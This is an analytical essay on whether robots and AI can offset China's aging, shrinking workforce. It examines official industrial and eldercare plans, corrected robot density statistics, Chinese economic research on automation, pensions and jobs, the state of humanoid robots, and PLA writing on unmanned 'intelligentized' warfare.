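# Automation as China's answer to its aging workforce: official plans, Chinese scholarship and the Western debate

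## China's shrinking workforce and what its official plans ask of robots

China's working-age population shrinks every year, and its factories now install more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Many observers connect the two facts and conclude that machines will do the work of the missing workers, and perhaps of the missing soldiers, so that an aging China will keep growing. Chinese ministries, economists and military writers have taken up parts of this argument, and Western analysts disagree about how much automation changes the outlook for Chinese power.

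Government plans only partly support the claim that Beijing is automating because of its demography, though commentators often cite them as evidence for it. Officials mostly argue for robots on grounds of industrial competition, and when they write about aging they mostly discuss care and later retirement. They do sometimes link robots to aging, but less often than the commentary suggests.

### Fewer workers, more people over 60

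Chinese statisticians usually define the working-age population as people aged 16 to 59. That group peaked at about 925 million in 2011. By the end of 2025 it had fallen to 851.36 million, or 60.6 percent of the population, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). It shrank by 6.6 million in 2025, and migration barely affects the trend, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), from the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT).

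The number of people aged 60 and over rose by 13 million in the same year, to 323.38 million. They now make up 23.0 percent of the population. Their number is expected to reach 400 million by 2035, according to AIK News' *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* (2026).

Birth policy can do little to change the size of China's working-age population over the next fifteen years, because everyone who will turn 16 by the end of 2041 is already alive. China had 14.7 million births in 2019 and 7.92 million in 2025, so the number of people turning 16 each year will fall by almost half between 2035 and 2041. In 2016 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security forecast a working-age population of about 830 million in 2030 and 700 million in 2050. If the population continues to shrink at its 2025 pace, it will be roughly 818 million by the end of 2030, somewhat below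 that forecast.

Officials discuss the shrinking workforce calmly. Wang Pingping (2026), who heads population and employment statistics at the bureau, described China's labor supply as abundant in January 2026. Wang also gave a count of 968.48 million people aged 15 to 64, a common international definition that makes the workforce look about 117 million larger. Wang's remedy was education, and Wang said China is moving from a demographic dividend (the extra growth a country gets while workers are a large and rising share of its people) to a "talent dividend" from better schooling and skills.

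### The industry ministry's robot plans

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes the national robotics plans. Its preferred measure is robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. Because density is a ratio, it rises when factories lose workers and keep their robots, even if they buy no new ones.

China's national five-year plan sets out the government's goals for the period, and many plans for single industries sit beneath it. MIIT led the drafting of the one for robots, the *14th Five-Year Plan for the Development of the Robot Industry* (2021), which covered 2021 to 2025. Its targets included increasing the industry's revenue by more than 20 percent a year and doubling robot density from 246 in 2020 to 492.

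The drafters justify these targets mostly in terms of China's rank among industrial countries. They open by calling robots the pearl on the crown of manufacturing and a mark of how advanced a country's science and high-end industry are. They say the main industrial powers treat robots as a front line of technological competition, and that China lacks accumulated technology, a solid industrial base and high-end products. Much of the rest of the document concerns speed reducers, servo motors, controllers and sensors, including details such as gearbox noise.

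The drafters mention aging once, in a sentence near the start that describes robots as important tools for production and daily life and as a capable helper in coping with an aging population. They never mention a shortage of workers. Their product list includes robots that help elderly and disabled people walk and bathe, fetch things for them or provide emotional companionship, in the same paragraph as robots for pruning fruit trees, finishing walls and drilling in mines. For ordinary factory workers, the drafters offer support for skills training and for retraining people who have to change jobs, which is an odd emphasis if the worry is that there will be too few workers.

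MIIT officials took the same position when they presented the plan to the press on 28 December 2021 (Qi Xu, 2021, *MIIT Holds Press Conference on the 14th Five-Year Robotics Plan*). Wang Weiming, the head of the ministry's equipment department, spoke about weak original research, unreliable components and the short supply of fast, precise, heavy-duty machines. Only Song Xiaogang of the China Robot Industry Alliance, a trade body, brought up aging, repeating the plan's phrase about the capable helper. One reporter asked about robots replacing people in dangerous jobs, which the national five-year plan called for. Wang Weiming's deputy, Wang Hong, replied with figures on robot density (51 in 2015, 246 in 2020) and an overview of the industries where robots could spread.

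In January 2023 MIIT and 16 other government departments followed up with the "Robot+" action plan to put robots to use in more places. Officials repeated the goal of doubling robot density by 2025 and added ten priority areas, more than 100 new applied technologies and over 200 model uses, according to Xinhua's *China to boost density of manufacturing robots* (2023). Eldercare is one of the ten areas, along with farming, construction and energy. The official summary gives the plan's purpose as "high-quality" economic and social development and does not cite aging or labor supply as a reason for it.

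MIIT published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023. A humanoid robot has a roughly human form and is supposed to do varied tasks in places built for people. The ministry justifies developing humanoids by growth, international competition and, further down in the guidelines, care, rather than by a need to replace missing workers, though they seem an obvious choice for that. It presents them as the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric vehicles. It wanted China to have a basic innovation system for humanoids and make them in batches by 2025, and to have a secure supply chain and an industry that counts as a new engine of growth by 2027.

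### Plans about aging, and the new five-year plan

Some official documents on aging give technology a larger place. In a long-range national plan on population aging issued in 2019, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, call technological innovation the primary driving force for responding to aging. They want more intelligent technology throughout industry and better assistive devices for old people. This is probably the clearest official statement that automation is an answer to demographic change, but it is general and sets no targets for the number of robots or of workers to be replaced.

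Five years later, in December 2024, the same two bodies issued an opinion on eldercare services that was much more specific about machines and narrower about their purpose. It calls for "humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces, artificial intelligence and other technological products", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Industrial Policy Drives Boom in Eldercare Robots*. A pilot program for 2025 to 2027, run by MIIT with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, pairs robot developers with care providers to test eldercare robots in homes, communities and institutions. These robots would save caregivers labor but would do little to help a car plant that cannot find workers.

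In its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, which cover the use of AI across the economy, the State Council encourages the use of AI in jobs that are short of workers or dangerous. It also tells officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation toward fields that create jobs. The opinions thus explicitly mention a labor shortage in certain occupations, but they also reflect a fear of too few jobs.

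The national plan for 2026 to 2030, in EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists robotics among the emerging industries and "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the industries of the future. The planners want humanoid robots to be upgraded and commercialized faster, but they give no demographic reason for these goals. Early in the plan they acknowledge that changes in the population's structure pose new challenges for the economy, in a paragraph that also refers to China's abundant human resources.

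The plan's chapter on aging does not mention robots, though it has a line about "intelligent assistive devices" in care homes. The planners propose more nursing beds, long-term care insurance, a gradual rise in the statutory retirement age and more jobs suited to older people. The chapter on employment treats AI as a risk to employment. The government will set up a survey system to track AI's effect on jobs, support people who have to retrain and improve the system for preventing large-scale unemployment. It aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5 percent.

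One target in the plan depends on a shrinking workforce, although the planners do not say so. They want labor productivity, or output per worker, to grow faster than GDP, which is possible only if the number of workers falls. In 2025 GDP grew by 5.0 percent and productivity by 6.1 percent, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1 percent. The government therefore expects each remaining worker to produce more. Robots are one obvious means, along with schooling, better management and the movement of people out of farming. The plan does not estimate how much of the gain should come from each.

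Plans for individual industries have to follow this outline. In the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), Takayuki Ito, then the federation's president, described the new direction as a shift from traditional industrial automation to intelligent robots with AI. The shift changes the kind of robot China wants, but its reasons for wanting robots are much the same as in 2021.

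### Targets and outcomes

The 2021 plan did well on revenue. The robot industry's revenue grew from 106.1 billion yuan in 2020 to 237.89 billion in 2024, an average of about 22 percent a year, with one year of the plan still to run.

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation (IFR) is the industry's international association and the source of nearly all the comparative figures in this field. Chinese suppliers made 55 percent of the robots installed in China, down slightly from 57 percent in 2024 but up from 30 percent in 2020.

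The evidence on robot density is less clear. For years the International Federation of Robotics published figures that ranked China near the top of the world. Its *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) puts China's density for 2024 at 567, third after South Korea and Singapore and ahead of Germany and Japan. By that measure, China had passed its target of 492 a year early.

The IFR's robot density figure for China relied on too low a count of workers. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a Substack post by ameliakmichael, divides the IFR's robot stock by its published density and gets a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. That is close to the official number of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private and rural companies. The statistics bureau's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees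 across all types of employer, plus 18 million self-employed. Using the 105 million figure lowers the 2023 density from 470 to 167 robots per 10,000 workers.

In April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics lowered its figure for China's robot density, citing updated labor data from the statistics bureau. Its *Robot density surges in Europe Asia and Americas* puts China at 166 for 2024, 22nd in the world and well behind the United States at 307. The revision also lowered the world average from 177 to 132, because China weighs so heavily in it.

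| Estimate of China's density | Robots in use | Manufacturing workers | Robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, 2023, old count | 1.76 million | about 37 million (implied) | 470 |
| ameliakmichael, 2023 | 1.76 million | 105 million | 167 |
| IFR, 2024, old count | 2.03 million | about 36 million (implied) | 567 |
| IFR, 2024, revised | 2.03 million | about 122 million (implied) | 166 |

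The figures of 167 and 166 are so close partly by coincidence. They are for different years, and the IFR's new figure implies a workforce of around 122 million, which suggests that the federation now counts the self-employed. Either way, the real density is about a third of the figure that most reports on Chinese automation have quoted.

China probably did double its robot density. The 2020 figure of 246 suffers from the same kind of undercount as the figure of 567 four years later, and since 567 is 2.3 times 246, the error would have to have changed a good deal in that time to undo the doubling. But the claim that Chinese factories are more automated per worker than American, German or Japanese ones no longer holds. Jeff Burnstein, head of the American trade association A3, told The Robot Report that China now trails other major countries but is likely to advance quickly at its present pace.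 That seems fair, since the revised density grew by 17 percent in a year, against 4 percent for North America.

By the revised count, more than 100 million people work in Chinese manufacturing, far more than the old figures implied. Robots therefore have more room to replace people, and the replacement has gone less far than it seemed.

The humanoid targets are harder to assess because MIIT used terms such as "advanced" and "secure". In May 2026, the IFR judged that the use of humanoids in real production was still limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. It interpreted the new five-year plan to mean that commercial use is expected toward 2030.

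### Why the government wants robots

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis argues that industrial policy drives the push for eldercare robots more than the needs of old people do. Much of its evidence comes from the content and structure of official documents. Made in China 2025, the manufacturing strategy of 2015, covers robotics at length but never mentions aging or demographic change, although the working-age population had peaked four years earlier. The national five-year plan of 2021 has long sections on innovation and manufacturing, but covers eldercare only in a small part of a subsection on population. On this reading, the timing also suggests that industrial policy came first, since MIIT named humanoid robots as a coming industry in 2023, a year before they appeared in the eldercare opinion.

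The analysis cites Japan as a warning. The Japanese government launched the Innovation 25 program in 2007 and spent heavily on care robots. Many people there hoped robots would make it unnecessary to bring in foreign caregivers, but Japan is now recruiting them in Southeast Asia and making it easier for them to work in private homes. According to the analysis, China could likewise end up with a robot industry but too few human carers, especially in poor rural areas that young people have left.

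Bert Hofman, a former World Bank country director for China, instead emphasizes that automation has become part of the official messaging on population decline. State media offer plenty of support for this. The Council's own analysis quotes China Daily as saying that in an aging country, "technology is being used to make up for a shortfall in resources". The 2019 aging plan and the line in the AI Plus opinions about jobs short of workers also fit Hofman's description.

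The two views conflict less than they seem to. Hofman describes how officials and their newspapers now explain automation, but they may have adopted that explanation long after the policy began. For factory robots, the Council's account of the policy's origins is more convincing. In its documents from 2021 to 2023, MIIT justifies robots almost entirely without reference to demography, and the officials who presented the 2021 plan discussed gearboxes but did not mention a labor shortage.

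But this argument has two weaknesses. An industry ministry will write about industry whatever else worries the government, so its silence on aging is only modest evidence of what the leadership thinks. For eldercare, the order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems. The industrial planners may have introduced the word "humanoid", but the State Council was already promoting robotics and other technology in care services in 2016, seven years before the humanoid guidelines.

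Companies have their own reasons for buying robots, which no plan records. According to IFR figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the largest buyers in 2025 were electronics makers (96,400 units), car makers (78,900), and metal and machinery firms (78,700). Jane Heffner, the federation's president, credits China's national robotics strategy with modernizing the country's industry. According to the same report, labor shortages also continue to push up demand, and the IFR expects the market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. The IFR represents robot makers and has an interest in predicting good sales, but a plant manager who cannot fill a shift has reason to buy a robot whether or not MIIT considered demography.

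## Whether robots make up for missing workers: what Chinese economists find

Chinese economists have studied whether robots can make up for missing workers across the economy. They have examined whether aging leads firms to automate, how much of the missing work robots do, and who supports the old when fewer people earn wages.

### The growth arithmetic

A country's output is the number of its workers times the output of each. For small changes, the growth rates simply add up:

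growth in output ≈ growth in the number of workers + growth in output per worker

The labor ministry forecasts that the working-age population (aged 16 to 59) will fall from 851 million at the end of 2025 to 700 million in 2050, a drop of 18 percent, or just under 0.8 percent a year. If employment falls at the same rate, output per worker has to grow by 0.8 percent a year to keep total output constant, and by 4.8 percent a year for total output to grow by 4 percent.

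To keep output at its 2025 level, each worker in 2050 would have to produce about 22 percent more than in 2025. If productivity kept growing at its 2025 rate of 6.1 percent a year, that would take less than four years, so the shrinking workforce would be easier to offset than talk of demographic collapse suggests.

But China is unlikely to keep up that pace for decades, and aging may itself slow productivity growth. Most of the research that Lian and Fu (2025) review in *Population Aging, Robot Application and Firms' Value-Chain Upgrading* links aging to slower growth, partly because aging hurts productivity as well as the supply of workers. If so, the two terms on the right of the equation are not independent, and robots would have to make up for lost productivity as well as missing workers.

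### One humanoid for each missing worker

In *Robots roll out, economies rewire*, Fiotakis, Keller and Todorova (2026), analysts at the British bank Barclays, project up to 24 million humanoid robots in China's workforce by 2035, or about 4 percent of the labor force. The bank expects the labor force to shrink by 37 million within the decade and concludes that humanoids could offset up to 60 percent of that loss, according to The Star's *Barclays says robots may offset 60% of China's population slump* (2026). That would be about 22 million workers, so the analysts in effect count each humanoid as slightly less than one worker.

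That is far too high for a machine that can do only a single task, though it may be too low for one that can work nights. The analysts call the 60 percent an "upper bound" and describe their assumptions about use, wear and domestic demand as relatively optimistic. The bank says in its announcement of the *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026), the yearbook that contains the estimate, that the figure depends on current trends persisting.

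Those trends would have to persist for a long time. Unitree shipped about 5,500 humanoids in 2025, Agibot 5,168 and UBTech around 1,000, according to The Next Web's *Barclays says humanoid robots can offset 60% of China's 37M worker shortfall*. If the three companies' combined annual shipments of some 11,700 doubled every year until 2035, all the robots stayed in China and none wore out, the country would have almost exactly 24 million. The companies would have to ship about 12 million in 2035 alone.

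The 37 million shortfall also depends on the bank's assumption that labor force participation stays at 65 percent. Each extra percentage point would add between 8 and 10 million workers, depending on the definition of working age. A rise of about four points would therefore close the whole gap without any humanoid robots, and China has already begun to raise its retirement age.

### Does aging bring in robots?

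If robots are to replace missing workers, firms in aging places should want them more. Wei and Gu (2023) used patent data to test this in *Can Population Aging Promote Innovation in Labor-saving Technologies in China?* They collected about 254,000 Chinese robot patents and calculated the share of all patent applications that concerned robots for 29 provinces from 2003 to 2021. They compared this share with the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over for every 100 of working age.

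When the ratio rose by one point, robots' share of patent applications rose by about 0.023 percentage points. The average share was only 0.4 percent, so this is an increase of roughly 6 percent. Wei and Gu also sensibly checked design patents, which mostly protect the look of toys and models and don't save labor, and found that aging had no significant effect on them. But when they allowed for the influence of the previous year's patents, the immediate effect fell to 0.008 percentage points, and they accept that their simpler model may have overstated it.

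They attribute about 74 percent of the effect to education, 11 percent to extra research staff and 6 percent to experience with imported robots. They argue that people who expect to live longer invest more in schooling, and that a shortage of workers steers that schooling toward engineering. The large share for education is doubtful, because China expanded its universities for many reasons and provinces with more graduates would probably file more robot patents anyway.

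A patent also does not necessarily lead to a working robot. Lian and Fu argue that many Chinese firms patent repetitive, low-quality innovations to collect subsidies. Wei and Gu control for general public spending but not for local subsidies to robot makers, which may well have gone to the same provinces.

*How Does Population Ageing Affect the Application of Industrial Robots?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) combines United Nations population data with data on actual robots in many countries. Liu and Wang found that aging significantly increases the use of robots, through higher labor costs, a better-educated workforce and what they call a weakening of the conflict between people and machines. Presumably workers object less to robots when other jobs are plentiful. The effect was stronger in countries with the strategy, technology and skilled people for advanced manufacturing.

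Aging thus probably does encourage automation, in China as elsewhere, whatever reasons the ministries give for promoting it.

### The robot dividend

Chinese writers call the output that robots add in place of missing workers the "robot dividend". A state-funded study published in Finance and Trade Economics in August 2021 estimated that this dividend could make up for more than half of China's labor shortage in 2050, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's industrial automation efforts give hope to struggling industries*. The study assumed that China would have 37 industrial robots for every 1,000 people by then. If that ratio refers to the whole population, China would need about 50 million robots, compared with about 2 million in 2024.

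To reach 50 million, the stock of robots would have to grow by around 13 percent a year for 26 years. It grew faster than that in 2024, so the assumption is much less far-fetched than 24 million humanoids in a decade. But 50 million robots would be about two for every five people who now work in Chinese manufacturing, and factories probably don't have that much work suited to them. Much of the shortage will also be in care and other services, where industrial robots are of little use.

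Theoretical work is similarly encouraging. In 2019 Chen Yanbin, Lin Chen and Chen Xiaoliang published a general-equilibrium model, a simulated economy in which wages, investment and output all adjust to one another. According to Wei and Gu, they concluded that AI can effectively counter the damage that aging does to the economy. Lian and Fu summarize the mechanism as AI replacing labor, raising the return on capital and making the economy more productive. A model of this kind shows that AI can offset aging if machines replace people as easily as its equations assume, but it cannot establish that this assumption is true.

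Two businesses in the South China Morning Post's article illustrate the difference. Zhou Di's family spent more than 200,000 yuan over three years on sorting and packing machines for its small rice mill in Hunan. Zhou's parents are nearly 60, and he expects automation to keep the mill open. A food company in Dongguan spent 30 million yuan automating a workshop for caramel treats and cut its workforce there by almost 70 percent. The machines in Hunan make up for people who will soon stop working, while those in Dongguan may have replaced people who wanted to stay. National robot statistics count both kinds of purchase the same way.

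Lian and Fu tested whether robots soften the effects of aging on exporting manufacturers. They used about 398,000 yearly observations of firms between 2000 and 2013 and measured the share of each firm's export value that originated in China. A rising share means that the firm or its Chinese suppliers are doing more of the valuable work, which economists call moving up the value chain. The share fell as a province aged, and it fell more in industries that installed more robots, so robots made this effect of aging worse.

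When Lian and Fu split the sample at the median level of aging, the result reversed in the older half, where robots eased the drag. They suggest that firms in places with older populations had a stronger incentive to develop their own technology, until Chinese components became good enough to replace foreign ones.

Lian and Fu's main result is less relevant to missing workers than it seems. Most of the robots in the years they studied came from abroad, and their measure deducts the depreciation of imported equipment, so a firm that bought a Japanese robot lowered its score by definition. Chinese suppliers now make more than half of the robots installed in the country. Lian and Fu also found that robots improved the quality of exports and reduced the harm that aging did to export volume, which bears more directly on whether robots make up for missing workers.

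The reversal in the older half may matter more today than the average effect. China's old-age dependency ratio was 20.8 percent in 2021, while the average for Wei and Gu's provinces between 2003 and 2013 was 14 percent. Much of the country is probably now older than the places where robots helped. Without data after 2013, we can only guess whether the pattern still holds at such levels.

### Who pays for the old

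Even if robots fully replaced the output of missing workers, they would not replace those workers' pension contributions. China's pension system for urban employees is largely pay-as-you-go, meaning today's contributions pay for today's pensions. Employers pay most of these contributions as a percentage of wages, and because robots earn no wages, nobody contributes for them.

Lin, Zeng and Xiang (2024), in *The Impact of the Rise of Robots on Regional Pension Revenues*, measured how much robots reduced regional pension revenues, using data on listed companies and provinces from 2012 to 2020. Nobody publishes the number of robots in each company, so they divided each industry's robots among firms and provinces according to their employment in 2012. They then used the spread of robots in the same industries in the United States to isolate the part of the increase in robots that was unrelated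 to local conditions in China.

When companies were ranked in 20 groups by exposure to robots, a move up by one group cut a company's pension contributions by about 4 percent. At the provincial level, an increase in robots of one standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) cut the revenue of the urban employees' pension fund by about 10 percent and the number of working contributors by about 11 percent. Pension spending fell by less than revenue, so the funds' finances got worse. The separate scheme for rural residents and city dwellers without a regular employer showed no significant loss of revenue after controlling for local finances and aging.

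These figures also suggest that, in those years at least, many robots displaced workers rather than filling vacancies. If robots had mainly replaced people who retired, one would expect more pensioners where there were fewer contributors, but the number of pensioners did not change significantly. Pay per employee also fell at the exposed companies, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of workers.

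Other Chinese studies cited by Lin and colleagues have more mixed results. Wang Yongqin and Dong Wen found that robots replaced workers but left wages unchanged. Li Lei and co-authors found that firms that imported more robots employed slightly more people, because higher productivity let them expand. Lin and colleagues themselves found smaller pension losses in provinces with many less-educated workers, who apparently found other jobs more easily. Because they compared provinces, their 10 percent figure is not an estimate of how much robots cost the country as a whole.

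Robots do not consume either. Workers spend much of their wages on food, housing and children, which creates demand for other firms. The income from a robot goes to its owner, who may save more of it than a worker would, or to buyers through lower prices. A critic quoted by the South China Morning Post expects falling demand in an aging country to discourage investment and innovation. In principle, a government can tax profits or spending to pay for pensions, but this requires a change in pension funding that automation alone does not bring about.

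### Cai Fang on jobs without applicants

Cai Fang, a labor economist and former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks the bigger danger is that people and jobs will not match. In the introduction to his book *New Trends in China's Employment* (2026), he describes "jobs without applicants" alongside "applicants without jobs". Youth unemployment is well above the overall rate, and graduates find that a degree no longer gets them hired. The government is raising the retirement age even though older people are less likely to work.

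This explains how a country can be short of both workers and jobs. A graduate who cannot find office work does not fill a vacancy on a sewing line, and software that takes over entry-level office work does not ease a garment factory's labor shortage. Barclays treats all of this labor as interchangeable when it adds up robots and subtracts missing workers.

Cai expects automation to destroy jobs in two phases. At first, AI removes low-skilled jobs and creates higher-skilled ones, so skilled people in effect replace unskilled ones. Later, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and, with robots, tends to replace all jobs. Cai sees the first phase everywhere and early signs of the second. He also doubts that the idea behind Wei and Gu's study, that innovation responds to scarcity, still holds, because AI loosens the resource limits that used to steer innovation. If he is right, firms will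 automate work whether or not workers are scarce.

In an earlier essay, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai warned that many displaced workers end up in less productive, worse-paid jobs. That would also reduce automation's contribution to growth. If workers who leave a factory go on to deliver meals, the factory's output per worker can rise sharply while the national average hardly changes.

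Cai proposed remedies in June 2026 in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. As translated in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he wants the government to pay for training throughout people's lives, with no arbitrary limit on how often they can retrain. He would move the minimum wage toward a living wage and turn the pension scheme for residents outside regular employment into a basic pension for all old people, with no contributions or conditions. He argues that the state has to reward technology that helps people work, because companies gain immediately from replacing workers, while the benefits of creating jobs come later and go to society.

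The pension proposal would address the problem that Lin and colleagues measured, because a pension that does not depend on contributions does not shrink with the payroll. Taxpayers would have to fund it, and Cai does not say what it would cost. It is striking that Cai, one of China's leading experts on its shrinking workforce, spends so much of his time on people who may lose their jobs. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, also sees a lively Chinese debate about the risk to jobs from AI in robots and other machines.

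### What humanoids could do in late 2026

Most of the studies above concern industrial robots, which repeat fixed motions. Humanoids are supposed to do the work those robots cannot. By the summer of 2026 some of these newer robots were doing useful but very narrow jobs in factories. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment makers that were testing robots from the company Aitu. The robots separate pieces of cloth and place them for sewing, which is difficult because fabric slips and stretches. Aitu reports a 97 percent success rate for a single product category and type of fabric, and estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.

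Another model, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer, according to its maker. On a line for seat-belt parts, it tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker. These are the companies' own figures, from tasks they had good reason to choose. They still show that a robot can work faster than a person at one station, which is worth money to a factory that struggles to recruit. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, said humanoids cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

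*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) describes a training center in the southern city of Liuzhou, where more than 100 humanoids stand in rows while a dozen trainers with headsets and hand controls guide some of them through jobs such as sorting crates and packing noodles. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement, and an experienced one about 50. Executives and researchers told Reuters that the machines struggle whenever a task departs from the programmed routine. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," said Tang Wenbin, who heads a robotics company.

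Only 23 percent of buyers are satisfied with their humanoid robots, according to surveys cited by The Next Web. The industry ministry nevertheless wants enough capacity to deploy 10,000 by the end of 2026.

The hardware is improving quickly. At the end of November, UBTech, which supplied the robots in Liuzhou, presented an industrial humanoid with more onboard computing power and an eight-hour battery, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). That is long enough for a full shift at one station, but to replace a missing worker, the robot would also have to adapt when the fabric changes and help at the next station when needed.

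## Soldiers and machines in Chinese writing on intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers also expect machines to do much of the work that people do now, but they almost never give a shortage of people as the reason. They call the coming form of war "intelligentized warfare", meaning war in which AI and unmanned systems are central. Much of what they predict for soldiers would suit an aging country, which is probably why foreign analysts often read a demographic motive into it.

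### The term in official texts

In the early 2010s the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, was preparing for "informatized" war, which the side with better information and networks would win. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) traces how the official language then changed. In the 2015 defense white paper, the government wrote that war was evolving faster toward informatization. In the next one, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), it added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Specialists usually translate *zhinenghua*, the Chinese word behind "intelligent" here, as "intelligentized". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*, the drafters attributed the change to advances in AI, quantum information, big data and cloud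 computing.

The PLA's National Defense University revised its textbook, the *Science of Military Strategy*, in August 2020. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, the editors explained in a postscript that they had to adapt the book to the shift from informatized to intelligentized war. Mayer's *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) argues that the new edition made intelligentized war the main model of future conflict. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has published the whole book in English in *In Their Own Words*, but the translation was automated, so arguments that rest on a single phrase need checking against the Chinese.

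Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in his 2022 report to the Communist Party's 20th congress, calling for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". The navy's newspaper then ran a series explaining the phrase. The US Naval War College translated two of the articles, including *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024).

These writers cite technology and rivalry as their reasons. Li Shijiang and co-authors at the National Defense University wrote in 2018 that gunpowder and the steam engine had each remade armies and that AI would do so again. Their colleague Li Minghai argued a year later that the way people produce goods in any age determines how they fight. PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, cited American plans for military robots as a motivation, according to a 2019 commentary from NIDS, the Japanese institute where Iida works. Each of these reasons for wanting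 unmanned forces would apply even if China's birth rate were high.

### Fewer people at the front

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles published between 2017 and 2020, 69 percent of them in PLA Daily. The articles' writers agreed that future battlefields will need fewer people. Li Minghai expected smaller units, and He Lei, a lieutenant general, expected people to work behind the scenes. Li Fenglei and co-authors at a state missile company had likewise written in 2018 that machines would advance to the front and do the fighting, while people moved to the rear to decide strategy and command the campaign.

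The articles in the survey also predict that fewer people will die in war. Other writers note that machines do not tire and can work in extreme heat or among poison and radiation. In the navy's newspaper, Zhang Long expected leaner forces with a growing share of unmanned units, but warned that AI may lower the threshold for war. Zhang presumably meant that governments start wars more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die.

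An army can move soldiers to the rear without getting smaller. In Li Fenglei's account, machines are scattered across the battlefield and people behind the lines control them through a network. Others have to repair the machines, keep the network running and plan what the machines should do. How many soldiers an unmanned unit saves therefore depends on how many machines one person can supervise and how many technicians each machine needs. The writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan survey recognize part of this, since they also call for better-educated personnel.

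Most Chinese writers on intelligentized warfare insist that people will still decide wars. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces wrote in PLA Daily in April 2019 that humans remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", because machines cannot match their creativity and flexibility. That month, Yuan Yun and co-authors at the Academy of Military Science proposed that AI could make many fast tactical decisions and take over some campaign planning, but that people should decide when to start and end combat and keep control of weapons that can cause mass casualties. A minority sees a larger role for AI. Li Minghai thought that advances in neural networks might eventually allow strategic decisions with no human involvement.

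Around the start of 2025, another PLA Daily article recommended that commanders make the plans and AI carry them out under human oversight, according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that the article based this on AI's lack of self-awareness and adaptability, and on the need for accountability. Better AI may weaken the argument about adaptability, but someone will still have to be accountable for bad orders.

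These writers also have a political reason to put people first. Mao wrote in 1938 that people, not weapons, decide wars, and a columnist in the army's own newspaper could hardly write that soldiers no longer matter. Zhang stays close to Mao when he writes that officers, soldiers and the common people still determine the outcome. But the proposal from Yuan and co-authors is too detailed to be only a show of loyalty to Mao's doctrine, and it would also keep many officers employed.

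### Who brings in demography

Few of these authors, if any, connect unmanned forces with falling births. Pollpeter and Kerrigan do not list falling births among the themes of the 52 articles they studied, and the writers Iida discusses base their arguments on technology. More recent work is similar. Sun Bolin (2026), an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation, presents military AI as a response to a new technological revolution and a way to make forces more effective. A PLA Daily commentary on humanoid robots focuses on their combat advantages, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’*.

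As with the industry ministry's plans, this silence is better evidence of how the PLA publicly justifies its machines than of what its leaders think. Both surveys mostly cover articles written before China's population began to shrink. Officers worried about recruitment might well not say so in a newspaper that foreign intelligence services read every day.

Senior Colonel Liu Mingfu of China's National Defense University found that more than 80 percent of combat troops came from one-child families, according to The Washington Times' *An Army of One Child* (2011). Ryan's *One Child, One Soldier* (2026) gives Liu's figure for all soldiers as at least 70 percent, up from 20 percent in 1996. Liu was concerned about how such troops would fight, but neither account describes him proposing machines as the answer.

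People still cite his numbers, but they are more than a decade old and look high. The American Enterprise Institute projected in 2023 that nearly half of China's men of military age would be only children by 2050. The PLA has traditionally recruited in the countryside, where many families were allowed a second child, so its share of only children is probably lower than the national share.

Most of the analysts who link China's demographics to military machines are foreign. The American Foreign Policy Council suggests that a shrinking pool of recruits might lead China to prefer shorter wars and rely more on unmanned platforms. Andreas Urbanski, a former Airbus and Google Cloud employee writing for a British defense institute, names demographic pressure as one driver of China's lead in unmanned forces, according to Vision of Humanity. A 2021 agency story in Lokmat Times attributes the PLA's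 turn to drones and missiles partly to a shortage of trained soldiers.

Montoya, Atkinson and colleagues make a similar claim about the economy in *Population, Power, and Security*. They write that barriers to labor mobility help to explain Beijing's reliance on automation and AI, but their footnote cites a conference paper on science education. These analysts could all be right that demography gives China a reason to automate its forces, though none of them shows that Chinese planners acted for that reason.

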